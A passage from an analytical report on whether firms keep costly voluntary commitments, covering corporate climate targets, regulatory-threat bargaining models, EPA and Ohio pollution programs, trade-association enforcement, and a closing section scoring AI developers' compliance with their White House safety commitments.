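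By their count, 633 firms (61 percent) met their targets, 88 (8.5 percent) failed and 320 (31 percent) had targets that "disappeared." A target disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before the final report was due and hadn't met it. For example, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements for that year and had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

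Some firms that dropped a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so a dropped target is not always a failure. To estimate how many were failures, Jiang and colleagues checked the emissions later reported by those firms that had promised to cut their total emissions. About 63 percent would have missed the target. If that share holds for all 320 firms that dropped targets, about 200 missed their targets without reporting it, more than twice as many as reported a miss. The overall failure rate would then be about 28 percent instead of 8.5 percent.

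Even that may be too low, because the study counts a firm that met one target and silently dropped another as a success, and it leaves out firms that stopped reporting to CDP. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

Results differed a good deal between industries. The percentages in this table come from the study's counts of firms.

| Industry | Firms | Met | Failed | Disappeared |
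|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 59 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Financials | 127 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Information technology | 102 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Utilities | 51 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| Industrials | 202 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| Energy | 28 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Materials | 121 | 51% | 14% | 35% |

Across the whole sample, 70 percent of firms in low-emission industries met their targets, compared with 56 percent in high-emission industries. A bank can achieve much of its target by using less electricity in its offices or buying it from cleaner sources, while a cement or steel company may have to rebuild its plant. The difference therefore supports a link between the cost of a commitment and failure to keep it, but it is fairly modest, since more than half of the firms in high-emission industries reported meeting their targets.

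Of the 28 energy companies, only two reported missing their targets, but 11 stopped reporting on them. Counting only admitted failures would therefore hide much of the difference between industries. Firms in industries where cuts are expensive may prefer to drop a target early rather than report a miss.

### What happened to firms that missed

Missed targets usually drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed. Only 26 of those firms acknowledged the miss in their reports, 16 of them explicitly. The press covered three of the 88 failures. On average, failure had no significant effect on share prices, trading volume, media sentiment, overall environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But announcing a target had improved firms' media sentiment and environmental ratings.

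The three firms whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares fell 4.2 percent relative to the market and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8 percent, and both firms received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news could have moved the two share prices, so these cases don't establish how much a public failure hurts a firm. But they suggest that a firm can be worse off admitting a missed target than hiding it.

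Under the earlier rule for when a firm keeps its word, q was close to zero even where r may have been substantial. The data also suggest that attention matters in another way, since firms with more press coverage of their greenhouse gas emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. But these firms may also differ in other ways, such as having more money to spend on cutting emissions.

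Firms were less likely to report meeting their targets in countries that priced carbon or required environmental disclosure, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more legal pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. Alternatively, firms in countries with looser rules may report successes that wouldn't survive scrutiny.

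### Ambitious targets and expensive ones

Jiang and colleagues found no association between a target's ambition and failure. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), an earlier study of CDP data, found that firms with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. Neither result fits the idea that firms drop whatever costs them most, since ambitious targets should then fail more often.

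A firm can complete a higher percentage of its target than another firm and still miss it. A firm that promises a 40 percent cut and achieves 30 percent has completed three-quarters of its target, while one that promises 10 percent and achieves 5 has completed half. Both have broken their promise, but the more ambitious firm has cut six times as much. If the aim is to reduce pollution, the result favors ambitious targets even where firms miss them.

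These findings count against the simple claim only if more ambitious targets also cost more to meet. Firms choose their own targets and know more about their costs than outsiders do. An insurer that can switch to renewable electricity may promise to cut emissions by 40 percent, while a steelmaker with no affordable alternative to its furnaces promises 10 percent. The steelmaker's promise could easily be more expensive. In a sample of such firms, ambitious targets would be met more often because the firms that set them could cut emissions more cheaply.

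Ioannou and colleagues found some evidence that difficult targets also change behavior. According to the study's abstract, the advantage of difficult targets was greater in high-pollution industries and for projects that required more novel knowledge. This fits the idea that a demanding target forces a company to look for new methods instead of making the usual small improvements. But it doesn't rule out self-selection, since the firms with the cheapest options within a polluting industry may have promised the most. The advantage was smaller where firms offered monetary incentives, so paying managers to hit a target doesn't appear to explain it.

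Emissions data alone can't distinguish targets that were hard to meet from targets that were expensive to meet. A better test would estimate what each firm's target would have cost to meet at the time of the promise, then compare firms with similar costs but different targets.

### Who commits, and who falls behind

Firms also choose whether to set a target at all. In a 2025 lecture summarized by ECGI, a research institute on corporate governance, Imperial College London economist Marcin Kacperczyk said that companies with low emissions are much more likely to make climate pledges than high emitters, which tend to make none. This is roughly the reverse of 33/50, where the biggest polluters were the most likely to join, perhaps partly because EPA had sought them out.

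Many firms that commit measure their cuts from a past year when their emissions peaked, so they have already made some of the promised cut when they announce it. EPA's rules for Climate Leaders were meant to prevent this. Yet about 72 percent of firms with targets are behind schedule, and on average they cut emissions 5.8 percentage points more slowly than their pledges require. Firms with fast-growing sales or large supply-chain emissions fall furthest behind.

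The finding that 72 percent of firms are behind schedule is consistent with 61 percent having met their 2020 targets, because the two figures measure different things. Researchers usually judge whether a firm is behind schedule by assuming that it should cut the same amount each year, but a company that replaces a boiler in the eighth year of a ten-year plan will be behind until then and may still finish on time. The 72 percent also covers targets with later deadlines, and firms will drop or revise some of these before they fall due.

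The evidence also conflicts on whether investors react to missed commitments. Kacperczyk said in the lecture that markets punish failure financially, but *Behind Schedule* (Aldy, Bolton, Kacperczyk and colleagues, 2023) found that falling behind did not affect a company's valuation. Jiang and colleagues found no general reaction to missed targets either. Investors may react only to the few failures they hear about, which would fit what happened to FedEx and Kraft Heinz.

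Lenders can put pressure on companies more directly. Kacperczyk studied 22 global banks that promised to reduce the emissions of the companies they lent to. Their high-emission borrowers then found it harder to get credit, while the clients of other banks did not. The affected borrowers responded in ways that were cheaper than polluting less. They invested less, held more cash and published more environmental policies, but their emissions barely changed.

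### Promises withdrawn before the deadline

The next large set of deadlines fell in 2025. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target that year, and warns that many targets are at risk. JBS, the world's largest meat producer, had promised that by the end of that year it would no longer buy Amazon cattle linked to deforestation. The Irish Times' *Weakening corporate climate pledges is a symptom of waning momentum* reports that before the deadline, journalists found suppliers who called the goal impossible, and the company had lowered expectations. JBS had already broken a similar promise, made in 2009 and due in 2011.

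In 2020 BP pledged to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It lowered the target to 25 percent in early 2023 and had abandoned it by October 2024. It now plans to increase production to about 2.4 million barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2030 and to spend less on renewable energy. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said the company's faith in the green energy transition had been "misplaced."

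Few corporate climate promises have as obvious a cost as BP's promise to produce less oil, which meant giving up sales. That cost rose in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil and gas prices, and BP weakened its target soon afterward. Rising cost explains the final decision less completely, because oil prices had fallen well below their 2022 peak by October 2024.

Outside pressure had also weakened. In her Irish Times column, the energy researcher Hannah Daly argues that public attention had moved from climate change to war and economic trouble, which made it easier for companies to retreat. This shift and the higher prices, which made the promise more expensive to keep, probably both mattered, but two decisions are too few to show how much each contributed.

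Pressure probably mattered more in the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. Its members, firms that invest other people's money, had promised to support net-zero emissions, and at its peak they managed $61 trillion. Large members then began to leave, and by early 2025 the initiative had paused its operations. Kacperczyk said in the lecture that once the big firms left, the others felt that membership no longer gave them much credibility.

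This kind of collapse can happen even if the cost of reducing emissions doesn't change. Part of the value of membership comes from the other members, so each departure reduces what the remaining firms would lose by leaving, which lowers r in the earlier rule for all of them. But staying had also become riskier, at least in the United States, where Republican officials accused climate alliances of breaking antitrust law. Some asset managers had begun to face outside pressure to leave.

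### A profit motive for expensive promises

In *Corporate Climate Commitments*, Acharya, Engle and Wang summarize an economic model in which a company might profit from a costly climate commitment even if its customers and investors don't care about the climate. Firms in the model face the prospect of a future carbon tax. A commitment is an investment in clean technology beyond what a firm would otherwise make. The extra investment makes the technology cheaper for every firm, including competitors. Cutting emissions then costs less, so the government can meet its climate goals with a lower tax.

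A large firm has more reason than a small one to spend money on clean technology that will lower a future carbon tax. In an invented example, a company expects to emit 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and pay a tax of $100 a ton. If it spends an extra $40 million a year on clean technology, the technology will become cheap enough for the government to set the tax at $97. The company would then save $60 million a year in tax, $20 million more than it spent. If the same emissions came from twenty companies with 1 million tons each, the lower tax would save each of them only $3 million a year, so none would spend the $40 million. Large investors that own shares in many companies can partly solve this problem, because they benefit when one company's spending lowers another's costs.

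In the model, private commitments could also make governments more credible. A government that can't subsidize clean technology may threaten a very high carbon tax to make firms develop it. Once firms have developed it, the government will be tempted to lower the tax, and firms that foresee this will invest less. If large firms have already committed to the investment, the government doesn't need a threat it might not carry out.

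Acharya and colleagues argue that a firm makes an expensive commitment because it expects a carbon tax, and loses its reason to do so if that expectation weakens. They use this to explain why some banks and other firms, especially in the United States, have left climate alliances. Political support for carbon pricing there had weakened, and large subsidies for clean technology had made private commitments less necessary. On this view, the profit motive can explain the withdrawals as well as the original promises.

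As evidence, Acharya and colleagues show that between 2016 and 2023 large firms adopted net-zero commitments earlier than medium-sized firms, which adopted them earlier than small ones. That fits the model, but it also fits simpler explanations. Large firms are more visible, as in the older voluntary programs, and can more easily afford staff to measure emissions and write plans. Kacperczyk's finding that high emitters tend not to commit is harder to reconcile with the model, because the firms with the largest future tax bills should have the most to gain from lowering the tax.

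The model also explains why firms invest better than it explains why they keep promises they have only announced. Firms in the model commit by buying or developing technology, whereas BP's 2030 target depended mostly on producing less in later years, so the company could still avoid much of the cost by dropping the target.

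## Threats, tax rebates and expulsion: when firms keep costly commitments

Firms faced few consequences for breaking most of the promises described so far. A facility could miss its Performance Track goals and stay a member, and firms that missed their climate targets seldom attracted attention. In some other programs, the government may legislate if firms break their promise, a firm may lose a tax discount, or a trade association may expel members that don't comply. If firms keep expensive promises only when breaking them would cost more, they are most likely to keep them in these programs.

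### Bargaining under a threat

In *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modeled what a firm will promise when promising nothing could lead to a law. The European Commission bargained in roughly this situation with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers over the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars.

In a simple version of the model, a regulator and a firm negotiate over a cut in pollution, a. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and the law requires a cut of m. Otherwise the firm cuts nothing. The firm accepts an agreement if it costs no more than the firm expects the law to cost:

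C(a) ≤ p × C(m)

The regulator accepts if the benefit to society, minus the firm's cost, is at least what the regulator expects from the law:

B(a) − C(a) ≥ p × [B(m) − C(m)]

Suppose that each thousand tons cut is worth $20 million to the public, and that a cut costs the firm a² million dollars, where a is the size of the cut in thousands of tons. The law would require a cut of 10,000 tons, which maximizes the benefit minus the cost, and complying would cost the firm $100 million. The table gives the range of cuts that both sides would accept.

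| Chance of a law, p | Smallest cut the regulator accepts (tons) | Largest cut the firm accepts (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 2,900 | 7,100 |
| 75% | 5,000 | 8,700 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A deal is always possible because the last tons are the most expensive to cut. An even chance of a required 10,000-ton cut costs the firm $50 million on average, while a certain cut of 5,000 tons costs it $25 million and gives the public the same average benefit. Both ends of the range of cuts that both sides would accept rise with p, so a more likely law generally produces a larger promised cut.

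In this example, the firm agrees to cut the full 10,000 tons only if the law is certain. But a law may bring costs that an agreement avoids, such as permits and paperwork. If these add $25 million, the firm will accept the full cut once the probability of the law, p, reaches 80 percent. The regulator would still settle for as little as about 3,700 tons, so the result depends on who bargains better. Segerson and Miceli also conclude that a strong threat makes the best level of abatement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

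Segerson and Miceli treat p, the probability that the law passes, as fixed. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant 2010) presents a model in which the regulator can raise p by building a case for the law, and the firm can first cut some pollution on its own. An early cut reduces what the law would achieve, so the regulator puts less effort into the case. Suppose the regulator would raise p to 50 percent if the firm had done nothing, but only to 32 percent if it had already cut 2,000 tons for $4 million. The early cut would then lower the largest cut the firm would accept from 7,100 tons to 5,900, and the most it would pay from $50 million to about $35 million.

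A modest early pledge can therefore save a firm from a more expensive one. Fleckinger and Glachant find that such pledges make society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. Both effects disappear under the assumption that the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass.

### Signing and keeping

Both models assume that the firm does what it has agreed to do. But few voluntary agreements are legally binding, and usually the regulator can respond to a broken one only by going back to the legislature. That takes time, and a firm would rather pay later than now. In Glachant (2004), *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, a firm keeps its agreement only if

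C(a) ≤ δ × [C(m) + x]

Here x is what the firm would spend on lobbying over the law, and δ is the value today of a dollar the firm will pay when the law arrives.

Suppose the law and the lobbying would together cost the firm $100 million, the law would take four years to arrive, and the firm discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. That cost has a present value of about $68 million, so the firm keeps a promise that costs $60 million and breaks one that costs $90 million. If the law could arrive in two years, the firm would keep promises costing up to about $83 million, so a faster legislature can matter as much as a harsher law.

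This firm would still sign the $90 million agreement, because signing postpones the law. In Glachant's model, the polluter will sign any agreement, however demanding, because it can break the agreement later and still gain from the delay. Signing a demanding commitment under this kind of threat is therefore weak evidence that a firm intends to keep it.

Lobbying has two opposing effects. A legislature that is easily lobbied passes weak laws, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But the threat of a weak law also does less to deter firms from breaking the agreement. In the simplest case Glachant analyzes, agreements have the greatest advantage over legislation when lobbyists have a moderate amount of influence.

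### Threats against a whole industry

Governments often threaten an industry instead of a single firm. German energy companies made voluntary agreements when their government threatened a carbon tax, and Norwegian companies did so when theirs threatened a packaging tax. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, use both as examples, then work through a case with two firms.

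Each of the two firms emits 10 units and earns $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units a firm cuts, so two units cost $4 and four cost $16. The government wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't make the reduction themselves. Any firm that joins the agreement must cut whatever part of the four units the other doesn't.

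| | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both join and cut 2 units each | $96 | $96 |
| Only A joins and cuts 4 units | $84 | $100 |
| Neither joins and both pay the tax | $64 | $64 |

If both firms have joined, either can gain $4 by leaving, because the other will cover the gap. The remaining firm stays, since leaving too would trigger the tax and cost it another $20. So one firm makes all the cuts and the other free-rides. This still meets the target, but at twice the cost of sharing the cuts equally.

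The remaining firm keeps a commitment that costs four times its equal share, because the agreement would collapse without it. Similarly, according to Lenox, large companies such as Dow and DuPont put up with free riders in Responsible Care because the program would probably have failed if they had left.

One firm will only cut so much on its own. If the government wants total emissions of 12 units, a firm acting alone has to cut eight and earns $36, the same as it would earn under the higher tax needed to reach that target, so it has no reason to prefer the agreement. If it expects the other firm to stay out, both may do so. Segerson and Miceli also found that free riding can prevent an agreement when several firms are involved. Dawson and Segerson are more optimistic, but the firms in their model are identical and know that the tax will follow if they fail, while real firms can hope to avoid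 it.

In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2003) find that the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines what an industry agrees to, which they call the "toughest firm principle." For example, if every firm has to consent and three firms would accept cuts of up to 30, 25 and 10 percent, the regulator can get 10 percent or no deal. The industry could then keep its collective promise easily because its most reluctant member set the terms. If an agreement can go ahead without the holdouts, Dawson and Segerson's result is more likely, in which a few firms keep an expensive promise on behalf of the whole industry.

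### An experiment with students

In *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) tested a program that combined a voluntary target with an automatic tax on total pollution. No government was running such a program at the time, so they ran the experiment in a laboratory at Cornell University, with about 140 students in groups of six.

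Each student ran a firm modeled loosely on a New York dairy farm and chose how much to emit in each round. Emitting 20 units earned the most profit, and students emitted almost exactly that in the first five rounds, when there was no policy. The experimenters then set each group a target of 72 units, or 12 per student. Students paid nothing if their group met the target. If it missed, each student paid a tax for the next three rounds on the group's total emissions above a threshold, and then the group got another chance.

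The experimenters varied the threat by moving the threshold. With a threshold of 66 units, a group that emitted 72 units during the tax rounds still paid tax on 6 units, and with a threshold of 50 it paid tax on 22. In a third version, the threshold fell further for groups that had missed their target by more. Members of some groups with the threshold of 50 could also talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round, but could not threaten or pay one another.

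| Threat | Rounds out of 18 in which each of four groups met the target voluntarily | Average emissions per student in voluntary rounds, early and late |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 66 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 14.8, 17.3 |
| Threshold of 50 | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 12.9, 14.2 |
| Threshold set by the shortfall | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 12.9, 13.8 |
| Threshold of 50, with discussion | 18, 14, 18, 18 | Not estimated |

The first column slightly overstates the failures, because a group that missed its target was taxed for the next three rounds and couldn't meet the target voluntarily during them. Even so, most groups that couldn't talk never met the target.

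The cost of cutting emissions doesn't explain this. Under the experiment's cost formula, cutting eight units cost a student about 6,700 tokens. If the group missed the target and then emitted 72 units a round, each student paid about 45,000 tokens in tax under the weaker threat and 165,000 under the stronger one. Every student therefore had ample reason to cut under the rule for when a firm keeps its word.

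Each student's cut was useless unless the others in the group made theirs. In the first round with a threat, 58 of the 72 students who couldn't talk to each other cut by at least the required amount. If each member of a six-person group has an 80 percent chance of cutting enough, all six will do so only about one time in four. After a group missed its target, its members had less reason to trust each other, and average emissions gradually rose. Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the students who didn't cut had simply miscalculated. In a small side test with individual targets, two of eight students still failed to cut at first.

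Letting groups talk almost eliminated missed targets. The only miss happened because a student typed the wrong number. But the experimenters allowed discussion only under a strong threat, so the results don't show whether it would also help under a weak one.

Students cut their emissions even when they missed the target. Under the weakest threat, they still emitted less than the 20 units they chose with no threat. By a measure of overall social benefit, the voluntary versions without discussion did about as well as an ordinary tax imposed from the start.

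The experiment was small, with four groups in each version, and its firms were identical. Its threat was also far more reliable than most real ones, since the tax followed automatically and students could not lobby against it. Real companies may know their business better than students know a new game, but they also face antitrust law when they discuss how much each will produce or pollute. In the published version, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) again conclude that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate are critical.

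### Metal finishers and a credible threat

EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers comes closer to a test. Metal finishers coat and plate metal parts and produce waste containing metals and solvents. According to EPA, more than 500 of them took part between 1998 and 2002, in an industry with about 3,200 facilities. Twenty states and 80 local agencies, mostly sewage treatment works, also joined. One of the goals was to use 25 percent less energy than in 1992.

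In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007) chose to study this program because it had explicit goals, data on emissions before it began, and a credible threat of regulation. They found no robust evidence that joining reduced a facility's emissions, whether or not they weighted emissions by toxicity. But emissions fell more where their measure of the regulatory threat was higher, among both members and non-members.

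The published version, *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, is more favorable to the program. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, members did no better than non-members at first but made relatively greater progress in later years. The threat helped to explain cuts in both groups, as in the earlier version. Members may have needed time to learn from the program or to install equipment, but the change between versions suggests that the estimated effect of joining depends on how researchers analyze the data.

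When a threat also changes how non-members behave, comparing them with members subtracts the shared effect, as it does with the common trend in the 33/50 studies. The expected Clean Air Act standards could have led both groups to reduce releases of the 33/50 chemicals, and those comparisons would miss that shared reduction.

The shared response also makes the metal-finishing results better evidence about why firms cut pollution than about why they keep promises. A firm that expects a rule in a few years may buy new equipment early, whether or not it has promised anything. The link between threat and cuts is also a correlation, and facilities under a greater threat may have differed in other ways, such as having more cheap cuts left to make.

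### Ohio's hundred invitations

Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative is a second test, although its threat was only implied. The state wanted to stop ranking among the most polluted in the country. In 2007 it invited 100 large emitters to join and gave them a month to commit. Fifty-three plants joined, including 9 that had not been invited. Some promised a percentage cut, while others named a process change without estimating its effect. All could revise their goals later.

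The recruitment materials didn't mention regulation. Griffiths and colleagues point out that if managers still took the invitation as a hint of compulsory cuts, all large emitters had a reason to act, so any early gap between those that joined and those that didn't should have faded.

Average air emissions fell sharply in every group of plants in the study. The matched plants are non-participants that resembled participants before the program began.

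| | 2003 (pounds) | 2012 (pounds) | Fall in pounds | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 participants | 1,006,000 | 312,000 | 694,000 | 69% |
| 264 non-participants | 272,000 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 63% |
| 48 matched non-participants | 801,000 | 352,000 | 449,000 | 56% |

Participants cut four times as many pounds of emissions as the average non-participant, but their percentage cut was barely larger because they had started with nearly four times the emissions. The estimates of the invitation's effect have the same problem. Before matching, Griffiths and colleagues estimate that air emissions fell by about 832,000 pounds more at invited plants than at uninvited ones between 2003 and 2012, or by about 375,000 pounds more in a model that uses every year's data. Both differences are statistically significant, but the invitation has no clear effect on proportional change.

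Joining looks more important in proportional terms. In the yearly data, it is associated with emissions about 59 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. But when the model includes both the invitation and the decision to join, neither has a clear proportional effect. The two overlap so much that their effects are very hard to separate.

Griffiths and colleagues' conclusion that being targeted mattered more than joining therefore depends heavily on measuring reductions in pounds rather than percentages. Pounds are a reasonable measure, since neighbors' exposure depends on the amount emitted. But large emitters usually cut more pounds than small ones even without receiving a letter. Ohio also chose its plants by their 2005 emissions, which may have been unusually high at some plants and might have fallen anyway.

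Even if the invitation did work, it may not have worked as a threat. A manager who learns that their plant is among the state's hundred largest emitters might worry more about newspapers than about legislators. The recession also complicates the results. Of the 358 non-participants with data, 78 reported no air emissions in 2012, mostly because they had gone out of business. The researchers excluded all 78, which at least avoided counting plant closures as successful emissions reductions.

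Comparing whole states avoids the bias that arises when plants choose whether to join a program. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bui and Kapon, which found that state pollution-prevention programs reduced the average facility's annual toxic releases by 10 to 15 percent, compared with facilities in states without them. But states that start such programs may also regulate more strictly, which could explain part of the reduction.

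### Tax breaks

With a tax break, the government imposes a tax first and reduces it for firms that do what they promised, instead of threatening to act if they don't. A firm doesn't have to guess whether a legislature will act, and its next tax bill is higher if it misses its target. Britain's Climate Change Agreements work this way, giving energy-intensive businesses a discount on an energy tax in return for meeting targets.

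A tax break alone gives a company a reason to keep a promise only if keeping it costs less than the tax break is worth. Suppose a company gets a discount worth $4 million a year. It will make cuts that cost $3 million to keep the discount, but it will give up the discount before it makes cuts that cost $6 million, unless something else is at stake. The government also has to avoid setting a target that the company would have reached anyway, because the company would then collect $4 million for doing nothing new and still be counted as keeping its promise. Companies know more than officials about what they can achieve cheaply, so they have an incentive to argue for such a target.

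The reward can also be collective. Suter and colleagues mention a tax on farmland in Florida's Everglades Agricultural Area, where growers get a tax break if phosphorus in the water falls by more than 25 percent. A grower who does nothing still benefits if the neighbors do enough, which recreates the free-rider problem. Other farm policies penalize farmers individually. Those who don't control erosion on highly erodible land can lose some federal benefits, whatever their neighbors do. Officials can check compliance with that rule by looking at how a farmer works the land, but they can seldom measure how much pollution runs off a particular field.

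### Expulsion and peer pressure

A trade association can't pass a law or levy a tax, but Lenox notes that groups of traders have enforced their own rules for centuries. The medieval Champagne fairs threw out merchants who broke their agreements, and in some New England harbors, lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. Modern companies can't destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law prevents them from organizing a boycott or raising a rival's prices. An association can still expel a member, but members can avoid any other punishment by leaving.

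The threat of expulsion works only if firms value membership. Membership may improve a firm's reputation or give it some legal protection, and firms with poor records may value these benefits most. A code that never expels anyone could therefore attract the firms least likely to follow it, as Responsible Care seems to have done.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programs covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the others had no such history.

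One would expect this pattern if the threat of expulsion kept bad firms out. But Lenox offers the explanation as speculation, and four programs are too few to test it. The programs differed in other ways, including what they required and which industries they covered. An association dominated by clean firms might also find it easier to expel dirty ones, in which case the clean membership would explain the expulsions. The study compares who joined, so it can't show whether the remaining members kept more of their promises or cut more pollution.

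Programs without any sanctions offer some indirect support. Griffiths and colleagues cite Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006), who found no difference in environmental performance between members and non-members of Sustainable Slopes, a program for ski resorts, during its first five years. They also cite a 2005 study by Delmas and Keller of EPA's WasteWise program. Firms with a committed chief executive were more likely to file their annual reports, and those that joined late or because it was free were less likely to. When a program has little power over its members, their behavior seems to depend largely on why they joined.

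The nuclear industry combined peer pressure with a strong regulator. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it evaluates how its members run their plants. Lenox cites Rees's study of safety regulation in the industry as an example of successful self-regulation. The utilities had unusually good reasons to make it work. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant that peer pressure had failed to improve. An accident would also destroy an expensive asset, so each owner had a financial reason to operate safely. Because these pressures acted together, this one industry can't show whether peer pressure would have been enough without the regulator.

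### How good the evidence is

Many researchers believe that voluntary programs work best under a strong threat of regulation. Segerson's 2018 review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites Khanna and Damon, and Coglianese and Nash, as having argued this. Of the kinds of backing compared here, threats have the best support. The models explain why they should work, and the metal-finishing studies found the expected pattern in a real industry. Climate Challenge also fits the pattern, since its utilities faced no such threat and joining appeared to have no effect on their emissions. The Ohio results are weaker support because nobody observed a threat there.

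The experiment qualifies this case by showing that a promise can lapse if the members can't coordinate, even when the threat is large enough to justify the cost for every member. Regular meetings between competitors might therefore matter as much as a harsher penalty, although only the laboratory evidence supports this directly.

The evidence on expulsion is one suggestive comparison of who joined four programs. The Everglades tax break and the nuclear institute are individual cases, which can show that an arrangement is possible but not how much it achieved. None of this evidence tracks individual promises and what each cost. The claim that strong backing makes firms keep expensive commitments therefore rests more on theory than on direct observation, even where the evidence that threats reduce pollution is fairly good.

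## What AI developers have done with their own commitments

Frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the current limit of capability, have been making public safety promises since 2023. They seldom face a penalty for breaking these promises, as is true of most corporate climate targets. The evidence on whether they keep them is thin, consisting mainly of one systematic scoring of 16 companies and the revision history of one company's policy. In both cases, most of the facts come from the companies themselves.

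### What developers promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

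The July text of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so it didn't cover products already on sale. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

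At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their core is the safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

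A framework costs little to publish, but it may later require a company to delay training or release until its safeguards are ready. The company's delay cost is what it loses to rivals in the meantime.

### Scores for 16 companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outsiders' analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

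The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Averages for individual promises varied much more.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Report unsuitable uses | 94% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images (eight companies that make such models) | 84% |
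| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Wang and colleagues give the score for model weights as 17 percent in their summary but 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, two met one and 11 met none, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

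### Cost, secrecy or poor fit

Guarding model weights is probably one of the more costly promises on the list. A company has to restrict access to the files, monitor its staff and accept that some research will go more slowly. The low score therefore fits the claim that firms fail to keep costly promises. But some inexpensive promises scored badly too. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws, which costs very little compared with training a leading model.

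The highest-scoring promises were mostly useful to the companies anyway. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Of the two terms in the earlier rule for when a firm keeps its word, s may predict these scores better than c, although nobody measured either.

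Secrecy could explain some of the low scores, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of a security system can help a thief. At least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible, but the scores don't show whether the silent companies had safeguards.

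Secrecy probably doesn't explain the missing reward programs, since such a program works only if outsiders know about it. Nor does it excuse a company that promised to publish. OpenAI scored zero on reporting its model's limitations and on reporting its suitable uses, though both would have taken little effort to publish. But the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all judgments, so a single zero is weak evidence of a broken promise.

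Some companies made promises that had little or no relevance to their business, which could lower or raise their scores. A few signatories largely don't train models and had few weights to protect, but they still scored zero on protecting weights for lack of evidence. The eight companies that don't make audio or image models received full marks for labeling AI-generated content.

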